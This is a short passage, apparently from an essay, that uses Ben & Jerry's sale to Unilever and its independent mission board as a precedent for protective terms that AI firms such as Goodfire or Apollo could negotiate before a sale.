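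Ben & Jerry's also shows what a seller can demand. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the sale agreement kept an independent board to look after the brand's social mission, and that board has since sued Unilever more than once. Goodfire or Apollo could write similar terms into a sale, such as continued service to rival developers, a right to publish, and an outside body able to enforce both. They would have to do this before signing, while the buyer still needed their agreement. Apollo's mission directors could press for such terms, but without a veto they could not insist on them.
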